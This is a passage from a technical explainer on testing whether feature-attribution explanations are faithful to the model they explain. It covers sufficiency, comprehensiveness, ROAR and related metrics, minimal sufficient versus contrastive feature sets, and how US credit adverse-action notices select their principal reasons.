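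One solution is to present the selected words only as evidence for the prediction. The model first predicts from the full text, a selector then picks some words, and a check confirms that the model makes the same prediction from those words. This order rules out reading the selected words as a summary, and it prevents the selection from influencing the decision.

Input reduction also starts from a prediction on the full question and checks that the answer stays the same. The word "did" passes that check. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many selections would pass, and that the procedure is useful only if the selector finds meaningful ones. They propose finding these by asking why the model gave its answer rather than one particular alternative.

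## How explanations are tested, and why the tests disagree

Many different selections of words can preserve the same prediction, so checking that the prediction stays the same doesn't show which selection explains it best. Researchers therefore score explanations and compare the scores. Since nobody knows the correct explanation for a real network, the tests have to rely on either how the model responds when features are removed or the evidence that people marked.

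### Keeping the rationale and removing it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark for models that justify their predictions with part of a text, and it includes two tests of faithfulness. Let $R$ be the rationale, $x_R$ the text with only the words in $R$, and $x_{-R}$ the text without them. The score $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. Then

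$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{-R}).$$

The sufficiency score measures how much confidence the model loses when only the rationale remains, so lower is better. The name is confusing because a perfectly sufficient rationale scores 0. Comprehensiveness measures the loss when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after words are removed.

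The toy model gives "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9. These are the results for several possible rationales:

| Rationale | Score if kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score if removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "nice", "good" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "nice", "very" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "nice", "very", "good" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

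"Very" and "good" are the best two-word rationale under the sufficiency test, but "nice" and "good" score far better on comprehensiveness, for the same model and review. The tests disagree because the model uses "nice" when "very good" is absent. Removing "very" and "good" still leaves "nice", while removing "nice" and "good" leaves neither "nice" nor the full phrase "very good". Unfamiliar inputs don't cause the disagreement, since the model's rules cover every combination of words.

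All three words together get the best possible result on both tests, so the tests conflict here only because the explanation has to be short. Carter and colleagues' method avoids this conflict by returning several subsets, which together cover all three words at a threshold of 0.65.

### Seven datasets with human-marked evidence

ERASER combines seven existing datasets in which people marked the evidence for the correct answer. The lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

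| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
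| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | the answer to a multiple-choice question about common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

Researchers can use the marked evidence to measure plausibility separately from faithfulness. One measure divides the number of words two phrases share by the number of words that appear in either. If people marked "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and the system selected only "ruby red-amber", the score is 2/6, or 0.33. DeYoung and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a match and combine the matches into an F1 score. They also compute F1 for individual words. For methods that rank words, they use a measure that is high when the marked words are near the top.

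These measures can disagree. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' selector and predictor on film reviews, with and without the human-marked evidence. Training with the evidence raised the F1 score for phrases from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered it for words from 0.322 to 0.285.

A low score may also be undeserved, because people often marked enough evidence for a judgement without marking all of it. A system that picks a different, equally good sentence is then counted as wrong. For three of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in at least some of the test texts.

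They didn't test the faithfulness of systems in which one network selects words and another predicts from them, because they regarded such systems as faithful by construction. They note that this assumes the two networks are independent. Joint training breaks that assumption because it lets the networks develop a shared code.

For methods that give every word a number, the benchmark tests the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. If $R_1, \dots, R_5$ are these selections and $R_0$ is empty, the combined comprehensiveness is

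$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-R_k})\bigr],$$

and the combined sufficiency has the same form. On film reviews, the results were:

| Source of the ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

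Attention agreed best with people, but LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness. On five of the seven datasets, attention did better than the gradient on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, the same kind of reversal as in the toy review.

The reversals are small, since the gaps in sufficiency were only 0.009 to 0.015. LIME came first on both tests for six datasets, so the tests can agree when one method is clearly ahead.

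### Scoring a whole ranking

Insertion and deletion curves test a ranking one step at a time. Sarpong and Commey credit them to Petsiuk and colleagues, who designed them for images. Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Deletion starts with the original and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. If $S(t)$ is the highest-ranked fraction $t$ of the features, the results are the areas under the two curves:

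$$\text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{S(t)})\,dt, \qquad \text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-S(t)})\,dt.$$

With a good ranking, the score rises quickly during insertion, giving a large area, and falls quickly during deletion, giving a small area. The table shows this for the three words that matter in the toy review, with areas calculated by drawing straight lines between the steps.

| Ranking | Scores during insertion | Insertion area | Scores during deletion | Deletion area |
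|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, very, nice | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.62 |
| good, nice, very | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.38 |

The order "good, very, nice" wins on insertion, and the order of the Shapley values, "good, nice, very", wins on deletion.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, tests the numbers themselves rather than their order. It makes random changes $I$ to the input and checks how well the attribution $\phi$ predicts the fall in the score:

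$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

For text, we can set $I$ to 1 for every deleted word and 0 for the others, so that $\phi \cdot I$ is the sum of the numbers assigned to the deleted words. For example, deleting "very" and "good" lowers the toy model's score by 0.2, but the predicted fall is 0.53 using Shapley values and 0.4 using the numbers from single removals.

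The result depends on which changes the test makes. If the test deletes one of the three important words at random, the infidelity is 0 for single removals and 0.063 for Shapley values. If it deletes a group of those words, with every group equally likely, the infidelity is 0.113 for single removals and 0.050 for Shapley values.

Yeh and colleagues also worked out which attribution has the lowest infidelity:

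$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[II^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr].$$

This is a least-squares fit, much like LIME's, to the changes made in the test, so whoever chooses the changes also determines which attribution scores best.

### Retraining after the removal

All of these tests run the model on altered inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photos correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

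Their remedy was ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the test that misses the encoding in the chest-pain example. Let $a(t)$ be the accuracy of new networks trained and tested on photos in which the average colour replaces the fraction $t$ of pixels that an attribution method ranks highest. The method does better than guessing if

$$a(t) < a_{\text{random}}(t),$$

where $a_{\text{random}}(t)$ is the accuracy after random removal of the same fraction.

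Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

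On three large collections of photos, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random at every level of removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random. Both compute an attribution for each of 15 noisy copies of the photo, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the attributions and VarGrad takes their variance.

Removing pixels ranked by a trained network does less damage than removing random ones, which seems strange. The encoding problem may partly explain this. The retrained network can detect which pixels are missing, and unlike random gaps, gaps that trace the outline of a dog indicate the class.

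Blurry maps also seem to score better on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's map raised its ROAR result to match those of two methods that had done slightly better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias of this kind. Smoothing may remove some noise, but it uses no new information about the network.

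A more basic limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROAR evaluates a retrained network instead of the one being explained. If the original model relies on the first "nice" in "nice, really nice", a model retrained without that word can learn to use the second. ROAR therefore tests whether the removed features held information found nowhere else in the data, not whether the original model used them.

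The retraining test closest to sufficiency keeps the highest-ranked features instead of removing them. It hardly distinguished between the methods, perhaps because even a random tenth of the pixels retains so much information.

### Testing the tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether tests of this kind give consistent results. They trained one network on the CIFAR-10 photos and scored four attribution methods and an edge detector that does not use the network. They removed up to 100 of each photo's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant. With a good map, the network's score should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are.

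The two orders of removal produced opposite rankings of the methods. The gradient multiplied by the input was among the best when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the worst when the least relevant were removed first. The edge detector, an image filter that does not use the network, did best on the second test.

Tomsett and colleagues can partly explain this. An edge detector gives low numbers to flat areas of colour, and replacing pixels there with the average colour removes little information. Some attribution methods also give negative numbers to pixels that lower the score, and the test removed those pixels first. Removing them should raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident about 59% of the photos, so its score could hardly rise. On photos where its confidence was at most 80%, the same methods did better than random removal.

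The best method for finding the most relevant pixels also depended on the replacement colour. The gradient multiplied by the input did best with the average colour, while SHAP did best with random colours.

The researchers also borrowed a measure from psychology that shows how well different judges agree. Here each photo acts as a judge that ranks the methods, and

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

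where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value in the experiment was 0.48.

Low agreement can occur without any error in the test, since one method might work better on frogs and another on trucks. But it makes a method's average score a poor guide to how well it explains any one photo. Tomsett and colleagues claim only that such tests can be unreliable, not that their results hold for other networks.

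*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another source of unfairness in tests for language models. Some tests mask words more or less strongly according to their attribution, so they can remove different amounts of information for different methods. A method might then score badly because of how widely it spreads its attribution values rather than because it chose the wrong words. The paper proposes correcting the test scores for the expected loss of information.

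### Three choices behind each test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement isn't error at all. They break a test down into the altered inputs it compares with the original, the response it counts in the explanation's favour, and the way it combines the results:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr].$$

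Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments. Sufficiency uses a single comparison, with $x_R$, and a higher score on that input counts in favour of the explanation. Infidelity averages the squared error over many random comparisons.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The tests fall into three groups:

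| Group | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | the attribution's numbers predict or track the changes in the score | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | changing the identified features changes the score | comprehensiveness, its average over several lengths, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | the identified features keep the score high, or changing the others leaves it alone | sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

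Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the fall in the model's score with the sum of the numbers the explanation gives those features. The prediction gaps add random noise to the features instead of removing them. Even tests in the same group differ in what they count as favourable. If changing the identified features raises the score, the explanation does worse on comprehensiveness but better on the prediction gap, which measures only the size of the change.

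The paper proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first. In its example, an invented model with four features gives the full input a score of 20. One attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only its two highest-ranked features lowers the score to 1.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but that a list of words doesn't specify what is being claimed about that behaviour. "Very" and "good" are accurate if the claim is that these words are enough for the score of 0.9, but much less accurate if the claim is that the model couldn't have given a high score without them. The paper argues that the choice between these claims depends on how the explanation will be used, and gives the example of the notices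 that US lenders send to people they refuse.

The toy reversal supports this view. It occurs in a model whose rules are fully known and involves no random sampling, so better measurement couldn't remove it.

However, the framework includes only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on original and altered inputs. It leaves out ROAR, which changes the model, and any test of whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about internal computation would disagree about what faithfulness means. Shanklin and colleagues find that the tests share a concept of faithfulness partly because of which tests they included, and they limit their conclusion to tests of this kind.

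### Unreliable tests or the wrong goal?

Shanklin and colleagues quote two groups of researchers who are more pessimistic. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) concluded that some tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin and colleagues (2025) doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal", at least for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as the atoms in a molecule.

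One way to check for unreliability is to keep the claim fixed and change only a detail that shouldn't matter. Tomsett and colleagues came close to this when they removed the most relevant pixels and replaced them with either average or random colours. Although the removed pixels were the same, the two sets of results had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77 across photos, which looks like measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues might reply that the replacement is sometimes part of the claim, since a lender could reasonably compare an applicant with an average person or with someone it only just approved. But it is hard to see why anyone would want an explanation relative to random colours.

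Another check uses models whose predictions have a known basis. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a word in the training texts that reveals the label, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. The same set-up could evaluate the tests themselves. If the planted word is the only thing the model uses, an explanation without it is wrong under either claim, so a test that gives that explanation a good score is unreliable.

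When two tests both pass such checks and still disagree, they are probably measuring different things. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a possible example, though it concerns features inside a language model rather than words in its input. In one of its set-ups, the attributions correlated somewhat with how much each feature mattered (0.26) but not significantly with the direction of its effect (−0.05), so calling them simply faithful or unfaithful would be misleading.

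None of these checks can show whether faithfulness is worth pursuing, because that depends on what people do with the explanations. Researchers could give some loan applicants explanations that score high on a test and others explanations that score low, then see which group finds more mistakes in their forms. If the scores made no difference, there would be little reason to optimise them for that purpose. Sarpong and Commey point out that studies of real tasks with expert users are rare, although they are often the most useful for decisions.

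In the meantime, they recommend reporting several tests along with any disagreements. That is good advice for a researcher comparing methods, but a lender that sends an applicant one short explanation still has to choose a test. If the applicant wants to know which entries were enough for the refusal, the lender should test for sufficiency. If she wants to know which entries the refusal depended on, the lender should remove them and see whether the decision changes.

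## What a sufficient part leaves out

Suppose a lender tests two entries on a loan form and finds they were enough for a refusal. The applicant may still want to know whether anything counted in her favour, what would have led to an approval, and how the model used those two entries. A sufficient subset doesn't include this information, some of which could change what she does next.

### Evidence that cancels out

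Camburu and colleagues invented a model that rates a beer by adding its scores for appearance, smell and taste, capping the total at 1. "Amazing" is worth 1, "good" is worth 0.6 and "bad" is worth −0.6. The review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" scores 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. "Amazing appearance" also scores 1 by itself, so the minimal sufficient subset is those two words. Someone who saw only this explanation wouldn't know that the reviewer mentioned the smell or the taste, although the model gives all three aspects equal weight.

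A minimal subset can't include features that it could do without, so the omission isn't a fault of the search. Shapley values do give credit to the other words, with 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad", but a reader couldn't tell from these numbers that the two opinions cancel out exactly. "Smell" also gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, as if the smell mattered five times as much. These gaps support Camburu and colleagues' suggestion to show people both explanations. The subset shows that the appearance was enough, and the Shapley values show that the smell and the taste counted too, so a reader can infer that the smell and the taste offset each other.

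Which opinions the subset can leave out also depends on the definition of masking. Deleting the opinions on smell and taste treats them as neutral. Under the any-value definition, "horrible" (worth −1) could replace any of the three opinions and lower the score, so the subset would have to keep all three.

A minimal sufficient subset can leave out an entry that a loan applicant needs to know about, because another entry cancels its effect. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk score is above 0.5. High debt adds 0.7, a missed payment adds 0.4, and a long credit history subtracts 0.4, so an applicant with all three has a score of 0.7. If masking an entry sets its contribution to 0, high debt alone is enough for the refusal, and the minimal subset contains only that entry. The missed payment might be a mistake in her file, and correcting it would lower her score to 0.3 and get her the loan,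 but the explanation "high debt" gives her no reason to check.

### What would have changed the decision

The missed payment is a contrastive set, meaning a set of features whose change is enough to change the decision. In the notation of Bassan and colleagues, a set $C$ is contrastive if

$$\exists z: \quad d(z_C; x_{\bar C}) \neq d(x).$$

The features in $C$ take new values from some other input $z$, and all the others keep their original values.

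The model that approves an applicant if at least two of three yes/no features are 1 approves an applicant for whom all three are 1. Changing one feature to 0 doesn't alter the decision, but changing any two leads to a refusal, so the minimal contrastive sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Under the any-value definition, these pairs are also the minimal sufficient subsets. Any two pairs chosen from three features overlap, so every minimal sufficient subset shares a feature with every minimal contrastive set.

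In any model, every sufficient subset shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If a sufficient subset $S$ and a contrastive set $C$ had no feature in common, some change to $C$ would change the decision while every feature in $S$ kept its value. This is impossible, because $S$ is sufficient only if the decision stays the same whatever happens to the other features. A set is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient, so one check shows both whether the set is contrastive and whether the remaining features are sufficient. A single feature whose change can reverse the decision must belong to every sufficient subset, which is why the common core described earlier is easy to find.

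An applicant may not learn much from one shared feature, though. The lender described earlier approves anyone who either has a guarantor or meets all nine other conditions. For an applicant who does both, the guarantor is the smallest sufficient subset. She would still get the loan if she lost only the guarantor, although the explanation might lead her to think otherwise. To be refused, she would also have to fail one of the nine conditions, so each of the nine minimal contrastive sets contains the guarantor and one condition.

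The guarantee also fails when sufficiency means masking with a baseline. In the example with the missed payment, {high debt} is sufficient and {missed payment} is contrastive, and the two sets share no feature. The same thing happens in a trained network. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), Watson, Gultchin and colleagues examined a classifier of film reviews that correctly labelled the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. They masked words with a placeholder that the classifier treats as positive. Keeping only "choose" was enough for a negative prediction, yet replacing only "even" with the placeholder made the prediction positive. A reader shown only "choose" would not learn that the prediction also depended on "even".

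Contrastive sets are often easier to compute than sufficient subsets. For a decision tree, a program can count the features that would have to change to reach each leaf that gives a different decision, then take the lowest count. This takes polynomial time, unlike the search for the smallest sufficient subset. For neural networks, finding the smallest contrastive set is NP-hard, but a single altered input is enough to prove that a set is contrastive.

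A contrastive set lists features but not the values that would change the prediction, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a complete alternative input. Watson and colleagues compare the two for a model that predicts income. With one counterfactual method, a person would in effect get the explanation "because you are not 44 and a teacher". They prefer to name age and occupation, and to add the easiest change to those features that would reverse the prediction.

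Some of these changes are useless as advice. Watson and colleagues describe a 23-year-old man in a German credit dataset who received an unfavourable prediction. When they let each entry vary independently, the options included getting a highly skilled job, or being 65 and owning a home. They then assumed a causal diagram in which a change to one entry affects others, so growing older might also change a person's savings or housing. The least demanding option was now to be 24, and another was to be female. The example doesn't show how reliably any of these changes would work, because they set the required probability of success at 0.

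### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Watson and colleagues also measure how sufficient or necessary something is, instead of treating each as a yes-or-no matter. For a condition $c$ and a decision $y$, they define

$$PS(c, y) = \Pr\bigl(d(z) = y \mid c \text{ holds for } z\bigr), \qquad PN(c, y) = \Pr\bigl(c \text{ holds for } z \mid d(z) = y\bigr).$$

The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the decision. This is the same quantity as an anchor's precision. The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the share of inputs getting the decision that meet the condition. For the model that approves when two of three features are 1, with fair coin flips setting all the features, the values are:

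| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Features 1 and 2 are both 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| At least one of the three pairs is 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Features 1 and 2" is a perfectly sufficient explanation, but it accounts for only half of all approvals. A low probability of necessity indicates that there are other ways to reach the same decision. The applicant with a guarantor would have learned from it that she might have other grounds for approval.

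Their method, LENS, goes through the candidate subsets from simplest to most complex. It estimates the sufficiency of each from samples and skips any candidate that contains a subset it has already accepted. It then reports all the accepted subsets, along with the probability that at least one of them holds when the model makes this decision. Unlike the method of Carter and colleagues, it can return subsets that overlap.

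On the German credit data, Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP for explanations of one to nine features. At every size, LENS's subsets had a higher probability of sufficiency than the features with the highest SHAP values. This is expected, since LENS searches for subsets with that property, but it confirms on real data what the toy film review showed about high Shapley values. They also ran Anchors on 100 inputs with a required precision of 0.9. Anchors fell short on 14 of them, while LENS met the requirement on all 100.

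LENS has to list every subset, so it can't handle a 150-word review directly. Watson and colleagues suggest using larger units, and for spam emails they treated each of the sender, the subject line and the first sentence as one feature. They doubt explanations of this kind will help much if the data can't be reduced to a fairly small number of intelligible parts.

Their definition of necessity also differs from what people usually mean by the word. An applicant who asks whether a feature was necessary probably wants to know whether she would have got the same decision without it. For the applicant with three 1s, changing feature 1 makes no difference, so it wasn't necessary in this sense, although its $PN$ is 0.75. The philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl defines a probability of necessity that is closer to the everyday meaning. It is the probability that the outcome would have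 been different without the feature, given that both the feature and the outcome occurred. Three combinations with feature 1 equal to 1 lead to approval, and two of them would lead to refusal if feature 1 changed to 0, so Pearl's value is 2/3. A lender that reported any of these numbers simply as "necessity" would confuse people.

### How the model used the features

A selection of features, whether sufficient, contrastive or necessary, does not describe how the model used them. Suppose one lender's model refuses anyone whose debt is more than 40% of their income, and another's refuses anyone with a debt above 20,000 and an income below 50,000. Both refuse an applicant with a debt of 24,000 and an income of 40,000. For both models, debt and income together form the only minimal sufficient subset, and changing either one could be enough to reverse the decision. But if the applicant's income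 rises to 55,000, the second model approves the application, while the first still refuses it because the debt is 44% of the income.

A list of features can leave out the direction of an effect. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates a population in which the effect of utilization, the share of a credit limit in use, depends on the rest of the record. For people with long credit histories, higher utilization always raises the risk of default. For people whose oldest account is less than about 39 months old and who have no serious late payments, higher utilization lowers the risk up to a certain point and raises it after that. A model that learned this pattern accurately could rely on utilization for both kinds of applicant, so someone told only that utilization mattered wouldn't know whether to use more of her credit or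 less.

An anchor whose condition is a range is more informative here, but it only shows where the decision holds, not how the score changes within that range.

### What people ask for

An explanation that included all of this would be as hard to use as the model. In a 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, Tim Miller described everyday explanations as contrastive and selective. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes, not a complete list. According to Watson and colleagues, Miller found almost unanimous agreement that explanations with fewer causes are better, other things being equal.

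Sufficient subsets fit the second half of this description well, because they are selective. But the selection doesn't depend on any particular alternative, and the alternative can determine which answer is useful. Suppose the applicant with the missed payment has a brother with the same high debt and long credit history but no missed payment, and the lender approves him with a score of 0.3. If she asks why the lender refused her but approved him, the answer is the missed payment, which isn't in the minimal sufficient subset. "High debt" can't be the answer, because her brother has it too.

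Miller's finding that people prefer explanations with fewer causes also applies only when "all other things" are equal, which here would mean that both explanations serve her equally well. The shorter one serves her worse because it leaves out the missed payment, the one entry whose correction would get her the loan without any change to her debt.

Watson and colleagues also apply the idea of contrast to scores. They suggest that a loan applicant probably cares less about why her credit score has its exact value than about why it is below a threshold such as 700. This supports explaining the decision instead of the score, but the rules for US lenders show that there are practical reasons to use methods that explain a difference in scores.

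### What US lenders have to disclose

US law requires lenders to give selective explanations. Under section 701(d) of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes "adverse action" must either state its reasons without being asked or notify the applicant that she has a right to a statement of reasons (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Adverse action includes refusing credit and certain unfavourable changes to existing credit. Shanklin and colleagues trace the requirement to amendments to the Act in 1976.

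Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the "principal reasons", and it doesn't accept a failure to reach the qualifying score as one of them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary with more detail. These are the main points of the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* on the content of the statement:

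- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- A lender that uses a scoring system can't omit any factor that was a principal reason. It has to disclose the factor even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
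- The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The first two points in effect require faithfulness. The last one allows lenders to leave out how the model used a factor, so the two lenders that refused the applicant with a debt of 24,000 could send her identical notices.

The commentary is clearest about automatic refusals. A lender that refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy must disclose the bankruptcy, and this principal reason is also a sufficient subset with one feature. For other scored applications, a lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among either all applicants or those at or slightly above the passing mark, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. It may also use any other method that gives substantially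 similar results.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. This is true of a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each entry. In a neural network, the effect of one entry can depend on all the others, so there may be no separate score to compare.

Lenders must still send these notices, although the related guidance and rules have changed. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that circular in 2025, along with a later one and much of its other guidance. On 22 April 2026 it issued a final rule amending Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever the lender's intention. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants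 and restricted special credit programmes. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on intentional discrimination, and that withdrawing the circulars didn't affect the statute or the commentary.

### A procedure for choosing the reasons

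*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a way to choose the reasons for refusing credit when the model is complex. The method compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It divides the difference between their scores among the factors, using Shapley values with the reference as the baseline. The factors with the largest contributions become the reasons. The bank later applied for a patent, but this doesn't show that it sends notices based on the method.

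The calculation is simple for a model that adds up separate effects. In a linear model, for example, factor $k$ contributes its weight $w_k$ times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. When factors interact, the lender needs the full Shapley calculation.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated credit card data, with a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25. The reference applicant was at the 75th percentile of every factor and had a probability of 0.016. The score was the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which the model uses internally. Nair and colleagues combined strongly correlated entries into five groups and explained two refusals. The table gives each group's contribution in log-odds, with its share of the total difference in brackets.

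| Group | Applicant with probability 0.294 | Applicant with probability 0.858 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Balance | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilization | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

For the applicant with a probability of 0.858, late payments are a good explanation by any of the standards above. The reference applicant's log-odds are −4.12, and the threshold of 0.25 corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. Adding only the contribution of late payments raises the reference applicant's log-odds to 0.36, well above the threshold. Subtracting it from the refused applicant's log-odds of 1.80 lowers them to −2.68, well below the threshold. These sums are approximate because the groups may interact. Late payments therefore seem sufficient for the refusal, and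 correcting them would probably reverse it.

The procedure serves the applicant with a probability of 0.294 less well. Her credit history makes the largest contribution, but adding it to the reference gives only −2.19, which isn't enough for a refusal. Her log-odds are −0.88, just 0.22 above the threshold, while the procedure explains a difference of 3.24 between her and a much stronger applicant. Her three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, and the paper's plots suggest that their effect is roughly proportional to their number, so one fewer might have been enough for an approval. The notice would put credit history first, which she can't change except by waiting.

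Combining entries makes the reasons easier to explain but hides details. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, credit limit and utilization as one group, because utilization is balance divided by limit. They acknowledge that when this group makes a large contribution, the lender can't tell whether the cause is a high balance, a low limit or high utilization.

### Compared with whom?

Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference. They discuss several, including the median of each factor and the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant. That nearest point would show her the smallest changes she needs to make, much like a counterfactual explanation. But they caution that the boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and that a reference that differs between applicants may be hard to explain to customers.

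Shanklin and colleagues argue that the notice should compare the applicant with someone close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and is meant partly to show her where she fell short. Such a comparison also fits the commentary, which uses people at or slightly above the passing mark. The procedure allows this kind of reference, but the worked example uses a reference at the 75th percentile instead.

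Even among references close to the threshold, the choice of reference can change which feature contributes most to the difference in scores. In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov compared a refused applicant, who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her available credit, with applicants who had only just passed. Against a broad sample of these, her late payments contributed most. They then compared her with the just-passing applicants who were most similar to her according to the model. These applicants had late-payment records closer to hers but used only 27% of their credit on average, and her use of credit now contributed most.

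Neither the applicant nor the model had changed. Both answers are accurate, and both use a comparison group that the commentary appears to allow. If the notice lists both factors, their order may matter little. But if the lender reports only the main reason, or if the applicant assumes the first reason listed is the most important, the choice of comparison group determines what she tries to fix.

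### Large contributions and useful reasons

Even with a fixed reference, the largest contributions can be the wrong ones to disclose. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else. The Shapley values are 2 for credit history, 2 for utilization, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilization alone would lower the total by 4, from 9.5 to 5.5. If the lender refuses anyone above 6, that correction would get the applicant the loan, while correcting only the late payments or only the inquiries wouldn't. If the utilization figure were an error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

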